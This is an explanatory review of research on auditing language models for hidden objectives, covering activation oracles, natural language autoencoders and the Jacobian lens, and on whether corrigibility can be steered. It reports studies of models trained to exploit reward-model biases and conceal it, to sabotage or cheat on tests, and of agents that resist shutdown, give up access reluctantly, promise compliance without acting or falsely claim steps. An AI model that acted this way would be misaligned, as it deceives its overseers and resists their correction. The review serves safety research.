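Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models have biases, and an assistant can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the model, it was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included scoring recipes higher if they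 contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices only the chocolate has found one effect of the planted objective, but not the objective itself, which is to do whatever reward models favour. That objective should also cover the five biases that the second stage left out. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on those five.

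Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but anyone who could search the data might come across the invented study.

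Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

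Interpretability tools and data search were both key to these wins, but the tools may have worked by leading the agents to the relevant training documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the invented study. When a developer audits a real model, the training data may not contain such documents.

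### Decoders trained on questions with known answers

A probe predicts only the property that its training labels define. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (*LatentQA*, 2024) trained a decoder, itself a language model, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. To make the training data, they gave the target model an instruction, such as "act like a pirate", and recorded its activations during a conversation. Another language model wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. The decoder learned to answer these questions from the activations, and it beat probing methods at tasks such as uncovering hidden instructions.

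*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation among the method's main challenges. Generalisation matters especially for hidden objectives because nobody has a labelled collection of real ones. The decoder has to train on other examples, such as pirate personas, and then recognise something quite different.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalisation by training their decoder, the activation oracle, on more varied tasks. The training set of about a million examples included questions about instructions, as in LatentQA, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations, a task that needs no labels.

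The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers therefore enter the oracle at a similar strength relative to h.

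In one test, the target models had learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden encoded instructions, the lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. In the paper's main illustration, the oracle also described the target's goal of giving hints. Karvonen and colleagues had never trained the oracle on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show that it can generalise to them. But the goal was narrow, and the target pursued it openly by giving hints.

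The oracle gave wrong answers about as readily as right ones, because nothing in its training taught it to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. In their version of the secret-word test, this changed the results as follows:

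| Per 100 questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 47 | 53 | 0 |
| Require 80% agreement | 18 | 1 | 81 |

The filter makes a reported answer much more credible but discards more than half of the right ones.

Agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. An oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and then reason from that text, just as a person reading the transcript could. Bauer and colleagues, who call this text inversion, tried to discourage it with new training questions about how a model's written reasoning would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

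The question can also mislead an oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one why a model had given a particular answer to a query about electronic locks, its output was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Simple changes of wording moved their oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. If an auditor asks "Is this model secretly trying to please a reward model?", the oracle might guess the answer from the question.

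### Natural language autoencoders, step by step

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a specific question, which helps when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two language models that start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a guess ĥ at the original activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average over many activations of

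‖h − ĥ‖²

The reasoning is that if the reconstructor can recover an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in it. The researchers report this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.8 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

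Copies of the target can't do either job at first, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer was learning to imitate plausible guesses.

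Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that let the reconstructor recover activations more accurately. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each. If "a recipe" leads to a loss of 0.5 and "a recipe about to call for chocolate" to a loss of 0.2, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the second. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

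The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore checked whether the finished NLAs relied on a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the recoverable information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

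### Editing a description to change behaviour

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They took the difference between the two outputs as a steering direction.

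Steering at that one token worked about half the time. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". The result supports the claim that the model had a plan, although steering towards "mouse" might make the word more likely without changing any plan.

A second experiment avoids that problem and is closer to the planted objective. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting difference in activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. Because the edit contained no number that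 the steering could have promoted directly, it seems to have changed something the model used in deciding. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, called confabulations. The easiest to catch are about the text the model has just read. In the couplet experiment, one description mentioned the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. When the text was about Korean historical records, another description named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

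Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns help an auditor decide what to follow up, but the researchers could check only claims about the text, and nobody knows whether claims about a model's motives follow the same patterns.

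A description can score well on reconstruction even if part of it is false, because the reconstructor may not use that part. Given "a recipe with chocolate, added to please a reward model", for example, it might use only the first half, so the score would be the same even if the motive were false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes such a clause as "riding free". The paper argues that an intervention tests an explanation more directly, because it checks whether the activation plays the role that the explanation assigns to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

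*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the reconstruction score with a floor, the average similarity between a reconstruction and activations from other inputs. If the similarity were 0.85 for the right activation and averaged 0.80 for activations from other inputs, the score would look high but depend little on the details of the description.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training itself, because the usual loss rewards only the best single guess of the activation. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or +1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best guess is 0 for both, with an average loss of 1, so training doesn't favor the more informative description. The paper's method models the whole range of activations that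 fit a description. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of confabulation.

Longer training does not reliably improve NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal a model's hidden knowledge and detect when a hint had misled the model or when it had fabricated something without saying so. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but scores on some of the auditing tests could fall with further training. They reduced false claims with extensions such as letting an NLA read several layers and tokens together.

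### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026) tested whether an NLA could find the planted objective by giving an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, various combinations of tools. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

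This is the best evidence so far that a text decoder can lead an auditor to a hidden objective without help from the training data. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. It mainly helped them see that a behaviour they had already found was connected to reward models. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

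The researchers also knew which layer to use, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. They trained the NLA on that layer. The text from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already encoded the documents about the Oxford study before NLA training began. It might decode chocolate from an activation and add the study from its own weights. That would still help an auditor, since the knowledge was in the model, but it would not show that the target was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

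### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which is designed to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. The method doesn't require a second language model.

The method measures how a small change in each activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. On a single prompt, the effect depends partly on what that text happens to be about. The researchers therefore average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which leaves the activation's general tendency. The result is one matrix J per layer. To read a new activation h, they calculate

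word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm rescales the vector and W is the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Sorting the scores gives a short list of words.

As a simplified example, suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the later score of the word "reward" by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 on three prompts. The average effect is 2 per unit. If that activation is 1.5 on a new prompt, it contributes 3 to the score of "reward", ignoring the rescaling. Adding the contributions of all the other activations gives the word's total score, which determines its place in the list.

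In safety tests, the lists contained words that the model hadn't written, including "leverage" and "panic". The lens produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. Sometimes the words "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model recognised a test. Removing these representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise hadn't.

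Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that models use these representations. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the work, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. The reviewer found the experiments on multi-step reasoning convincing because replacing an intermediate concept changed the final answer in the expected way. But in the test-awareness experiment, removing "fake" might only stop the model from writing that the scenario is fake, and what it writes affects what it does next. The reviewer was impressed that the lens had detected "reward" in the model with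 the planted objective, but cautioned that such training may make that subject appear in a model's activations in every context. The reviewer recommends the lens for generating hypotheses but considers it less useful for confirming them.

### When a decoder finds nothing

The Jacobian lens finds concepts that the model is in a position to put into words, so it would miss an objective that influenced the model's choices without making it more likely to write about that objective. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, so it could find "reward" but not "please the reward model without being noticed". An objective stored entirely in the weights, like the thermostat's fixed target, may not appear in the activations.

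Finding no suspicious words in the text decoded from a model's activations can be weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a hidden objective, and that suspicious words appear in the text from 40% of those models and 5% of the others. If the words appear, the probability of a hidden objective rises from 10% to 47%. If they don't, it falls only to about 7%.

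NLAs have also missed suspicions that a model put in writing. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the transcripts did. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on only 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model had written it.

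Activation oracles can miss things because they tend to answer "No". On one set of yes-or-no questions about flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when they ranked the cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", a case with flattery ranked above a case without it 83% of the time. An auditor who read only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained nothing useful.

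### From a reading to an objective

None of these methods has established an objective by itself. They differ mainly in what the researcher supplies and in what the output leaves uncertain:

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Output | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A question | An answer | The oracle may have guessed from the question or the surrounding text |
| Natural language autoencoder | No specific question | A description | Some of its claims may be false |
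| Jacobian lens | No question | A list of words | The words may describe a goal, a worry or the topic |

The NLA and the lens are better suited to finding an objective that nobody suspects, because the auditor doesn't have to name it first. But even a correct reading may reveal something the model knows instead of a goal it has. In the NLA audit, a report counted as a success if it showed that the model knew its biases had been documented. A model could know this and still add chocolate to recipes out of habit, just as a person can know that advertisers encouraged a habit without wanting to please the advertisers.

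The text decoder's output could give an auditor the idea for a test that distinguishes a set of learned habits from a goal of pleasing reward models. The auditor would tell the model that reward models have a new bias, such as favoring answers that mention bridges. A model with only the old habits should ignore this, while one with the goal should start mentioning bridges, and stop if told that reward models now dislike them. If suppressing a "reward" representation then removed both the mentions of bridges and the old habit of adding chocolate, while leaving the model's other abilities intact, the auditor would have good evidence that both behaviors come from the same objective.

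### Comparing tools on many models

Results from one planted objective may not carry over to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

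An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
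| Varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools used another language model to generate many different prompts, without examining the internals of the model being audited. These prompts often drew out text resembling that model's training data. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those faults.

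Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. Activation oracles were among the strongest of these tools. In one such model, the auditor found the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, 15 with each of two prompting tools, and 1 with chat alone. With the stronger training against confession, however, the tools that use activations lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points on average.

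Useful evidence didn't always lead the auditors to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It may narrow with better auditors, since these ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available.

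AuditBench mostly tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, which is easier than identifying the objective behind it. The behaviours also come from narrow training, and may be easier to find than goals that nobody planted. The advantage of prompting may not extend to models that strategically underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors could not identify such models from their inputs and outputs alone.

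Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent worked together to audit five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

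## Is corrigibility a setting that can be located and adjusted?

Even after an auditor finds a hidden objective, developers can change it only if the model lets them. If a model's willingness to accept correction depended on one quantity inside the network, developers could check that quantity before release and raise it if it was too low, without working out the model's goals.

### What a single setting would have to do

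If corrigibility is a setting that can be located and adjusted, some quantity inside the network must rise and fall with the model's willingness to accept correction in many kinds of situation, and changing that quantity must change what the model does. Alternatively, corrigibility could be a by-product of the model's goals, its beliefs about what will happen if it stops, and its picture of how an AI assistant behaves.

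Behaviour alone can't separate these possibilities, as a toy model shows. Suppose that a system gives each option the score

T + cD

where T is the option's value for the task, D is its value as deference to the people in charge, and c is the weight the system gives to deference. An operator asks the system to stop. Stopping has D = 1 and continuing has D = 0.

| System | c | Belief about the unfinished task | Score for stopping | Score for continuing |
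|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Nobody else will finish it | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | Another system will finish it | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 |

Both systems stop by the same margin, so a probe that predicted stopping would give the same reading for both. If the second system learns that nobody will finish the task, its score for stopping falls to 3 and it continues. The first system isn't safe in every case either, because it would continue if finishing the task were worth 10 instead of 5.

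Steering can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the second system now believes nobody will finish the task. A researcher could raise c from 1 to 5, or add 4 directly to the score for stopping. Either change brings that score to 7, and the system obeys the operator. But if a stranger with no authority asks it to stop, D is 0 for both options, so raising c has no effect and the system keeps working. The direct addition makes it stop for the stranger as well. Corrigibility is a disposition towards the people responsible for a system, so only the change in c makes the system more corrigible.

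### Steering answers about correction and survival

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions to look for a corrigibility direction. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. The researchers made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences between the copies to get the direction. They used the same method to build a direction for survival instinct, a preference for staying in operation.

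They then added or subtracted each direction at every token after the user's prompt. On 50 new multiple-choice questions, they measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a ten-point scale.

| Behaviour | Test | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
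| Corrigibility | Multiple choice | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Corrigibility | Free-form | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | Multiple choice | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Survival instinct | Free-form | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

Both directions shifted the answers as intended, even in a format that the researchers had not used to build them. However, other methods worked about as well or better. A system prompt encouraging corrigibility raised the multiple-choice figure to 79% without steering. A prompt encouraging the opposite cut the steered figure from 83% to 59%, close to its level before steering. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions raised the free-form corrigibility rating to 6.49. Steering harder was not an option because larger multipliers made the text worse.

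It's also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers supplied the answer letters, so the activations come from a model reading an answer it may not have chosen. A commenter on *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a post about the method, pointed out that a model could choose the same answer for very different reasons. For example, it might reject a change out of open rebellion or as part of a plan to look stupid. An average over many questions would blend such reasons. The questions also ask the model to describe itself, so the direction could represent how an agreeable AI talks about being changed.

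### Side effects, and more than one direction

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility also weakened its refusals. The unsteered model complied with 28.7% of 320 harmful requests, and adding a corrigibility direction raised this to 45.0%.

The survival-instinct direction also weakened refusals, which is hard to explain by greater compliance with everyone, because there is no obvious reason why a model that resists shutdown should be more willing to help criminals. Aravindan and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier work, that steering makes the stock phrases that open a refusal less likely. If so, the side effect would reveal little about what either direction means.

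They also searched for a replacement direction that would produce nearly the same later activations as the original direction on ordinary prompts, and nearly the same as no steering on harmful prompts. The replacement kept the effect on answers about corrigibility and brought compliance with harmful requests back to around its unsteered level. This helps anyone who wants to use steering, but it weakens the case that the original direction was the corrigibility setting, because at least two directions produced the corrigible answers. Aravindan and colleagues also cite a report of more than 800 perpendicular directions that each made one model write code.

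### Shutdown choices in a small model

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) focuses on shutdown. The model read invented scenarios and chose between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. The process was Qwen itself in some scenarios and another program in others. Control scenarios involved no shutdown. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, swapping the order of the answers.

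The method detects shutdown scenarios and steers the model in separate steps. The detector is a classifier that uses activations from three layers and Jacobian-lens scores for words such as "survival" and "shutdown". For steering, Davaripour calculated how the difference between the model's scores for KEEP and STOP changes with each activation at one layer, then averaged the results over 24 training scenarios. These averages form a direction, and pushing the activations against it should favour STOP.

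The procedure steers the model only when the detector reports a shutdown scenario and the model's answer is KEEP. It tries five strengths, from weakest to strongest, and accepts the first that changes the answer to STOP while meeting two limits. KEEP and STOP must together retain at least half of the total probability, and their combined share must fall by no more than 2 percentage points. Without these limits, the answer might change only because steering had disrupted the model. If no strength passes, the procedure uses the original answer.

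These are the results on scenarios that Davaripour had set aside for the final test. The last two columns count each order of the answers separately and include only detected shutdown scenarios:

| Scenario | Detected as shutdown | KEEP answers before steering | Changed to STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen shuts down | 34 of 48 | 33 | 2 |
| Another program shuts down | 38 of 48 | 51 | 0 |
| No shutdown | 8 of 96 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

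The detector found 75% of the shutdown scenarios, and 90% of its detections were correct. But it was trained to recognise the topic of shutdown, and a model can recognise that topic whether or not it is willing to stop. Steering, which does bear on corrigibility, changed only 2 of 84 answers, and the overall share of STOP answers rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. In both cases, the model had already chosen STOP when the options were in the other order, so steering may only have changed choices that were nearly even.

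None of the 192 control answers changed, but this offers little reassurance. The detector let only 8 control scenarios through, so steering could have affected at most 16 of those answers. At the success rate on shutdown scenarios, we would expect it to change fewer than one.

The small effect isn't strong evidence against a corrigibility setting either. The model is tiny, the safeguards ruled out large pushes, and Davaripour did not compare layers systematically. Davaripour suggests that shutdown of the model itself and shutdown of other programs may need separate directions. Davaripour also did not give random directions the same five attempts, so even the two successes may be partly due to repeated trying.

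### How reliable steering directions are

Steering can work on average while still moving many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 sets of questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that, for several behaviours, this happened to nearly half of the answers. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect in about a third of all cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

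Corrigibility was one of the easier behaviours to steer in Tan and colleagues' tests. But the steering direction worked better when the corrigible answer was option B than when it was option A, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training questions, so some of the measured effect depends on the format of the test. Directions also tended to work less well when the prompt changed, and they transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. But developers would want to use a corrigibility direction when the model's behaviour has changed from accepting correction to resisting it.

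Braun and colleagues also built directions from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet the directions steered about equally well on average. If each behaviour had one internal setting and the method recovered it, the directions should have been much more alike.

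Researchers can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences behind the average point in similar directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several predictors and got the best results with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

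In the earlier maze example, the direction between the cheese runs and the gem runs was (3, −1), so ‖v‖² is 9 + 1 = 10. Each of the two activations has a sample variance of 1 within each group, so the total variance is 4 and the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. If the runs were twice as spread out around the same averages, the total variance would be 16 and the ratio would be 10/16 = 0.625.

Across six models, this ratio correlated with how strongly steering worked at 0.69 to 0.82, so it accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the variation. In artificial data with a known true direction, it closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one. Bhattarai and Alhanai used 38 datasets, none of which was the corrigibility or survival-instinct set. A high ratio also wouldn't show that a direction represents corrigibility, because the two groups of activations could be far apart for some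 other reason.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicted steering success from how often applying the model's output stage to an intermediate layer already gave the right answer. This worked well for concepts with one-word answers, such as the continent a country is in, but it would be hard to apply to corrigibility, which has no single right word.

Some models also recover from steering by themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. It did this in only 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. The same tendency could protect a model from malicious steering, but could also undo a developer's attempt to make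 it more corrigible.

### Refusal and character traits

The evidence for a single direction is stronger for refusing harmful requests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests that resemble Zou and colleagues': adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress it. Removal, or ablation, takes out only the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

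h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

According to Davaripour's summary, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that each of 13 chat models had a direction that controls refusal. But *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes refusal as depending on "one or more directions", and an experiment by Glass and colleagues also suggests that models have other ways to refuse. In that experiment, fine-tuning restored most of a model's refusals even though the edit against the refusal direction stayed in place.

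Refusal may be easier to locate and adjust than corrigibility. A model usually refuses in its first few words, with stock phrases that hardly depend on the request. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* proposes steering only the first token of the response as a less intrusive way to produce a refusal. Corrigibility has no comparable moment, since an agent may agree to shut down, then keep working for ten more steps and never call the shutdown tool.

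Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are contrast directions for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. If corrigibility is a trait of this kind, it may belong to the character that the model is playing. The readings of Gilg and colleagues' preference direction, for instance, changed with Gemma's character. If the readings of a corrigibility direction also changed with the character, the direction could control the assistant's answers but reveal little about how the model would respond to correction in another role. Researchers could check this by measuring the direction while the model plays one character and steering with it while the model plays others.

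### From answers to actions

The corrigibility experiments on Llama 2 and the Qwen models all scored the models' answers. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what 15 models do when they have tools. A simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to stop for a security update, and the agent finds out that stopping means deletion. AI judges rate how far the agent resists, and fixed rules check the record of its tool use.

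The agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 35% of the episodes with resistance, the agent promised to take the required step but never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Someone who read only the conversation could have mistaken these cases, more than a tenth of all episodes, for compliance. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare multiple-choice answers with later actions, but their results are a good reason not to treat agreement as a substitute for compliance.

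Their results give the single-setting hypothesis some support. Models that resisted more in one group of scenarios also tended to resist more in another, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so each model seems to have a fairly general tendency. But the situation also mattered a great deal. Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power (69% of episodes), while resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes.

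In the toy model, the clinic's notes raise the task value of continuing but don't change c. This result is therefore compatible with a constant c, but knowing c would not have been enough to predict what the agent did.

Different changes to the scenarios also reduced different kinds of resistance. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, resistance in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while resistance in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, resistance citing the task fell by roughly half and resistance citing its own fate did not change. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but this pattern is easier to explain if at least two influences drive resistance than if only one does.

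*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop for the right people. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking whether a request came from the trusted operator. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests when it had the tool. On another set, it failed to comply with 11.7% with the tool and 47.5% without it. Some agents kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the task.

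The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working, where the right response is to ignore them. These results are from the second set of tasks, without the checking tool:

| Model | Failed to stop when asked directly | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
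| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Apart from DeepSeek, the models that stopped most reliably when asked were also the easiest to stop with a hidden request. The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how ready they were to stop in general. Steering that made them readier to stop would improve the first column and worsen the second, as adding directly to the stopping score does in the toy model. On a benchmark with only genuine requests, this would look like a gain in corrigibility.

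No published experiment appears to have located or steered corrigibility inside a frontier model. The steering results on corrigibility and shutdown come from models with between 0.8 and 14 billion parameters, and the studies of stronger agents measured only behaviour. Developers may have run such experiments privately. Outside researchers could start with Qwen 3.8 27B, which has open weights and resisted most often on average in Biyani and colleagues' main tests. They could compute a corrigibility direction from questions and apply it while the model worked as an agent. If the direction were a general setting, the agent should stop more often for its operator but not for hidden requests, and it should also report its own faults and give up access more readily. If the only change were that the agent stopped more often for anyone who asked, the direction would control stopping rather than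 corrigibility in general.

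## How a search can find something that is not there

Researchers make a false identification when they give the wrong label to something a search has found, such as calling a direction "corrigibility" when it makes an agent stop for anyone. Contrast-Consistent Search produced this kind of error when it picked out the word "Banana" instead of truth, and text decoders can produce it by describing a motive the network doesn't have. The error can come from the probe, the intervention or the choice of data, so no single check catches it.

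### A probe that learns the task by itself

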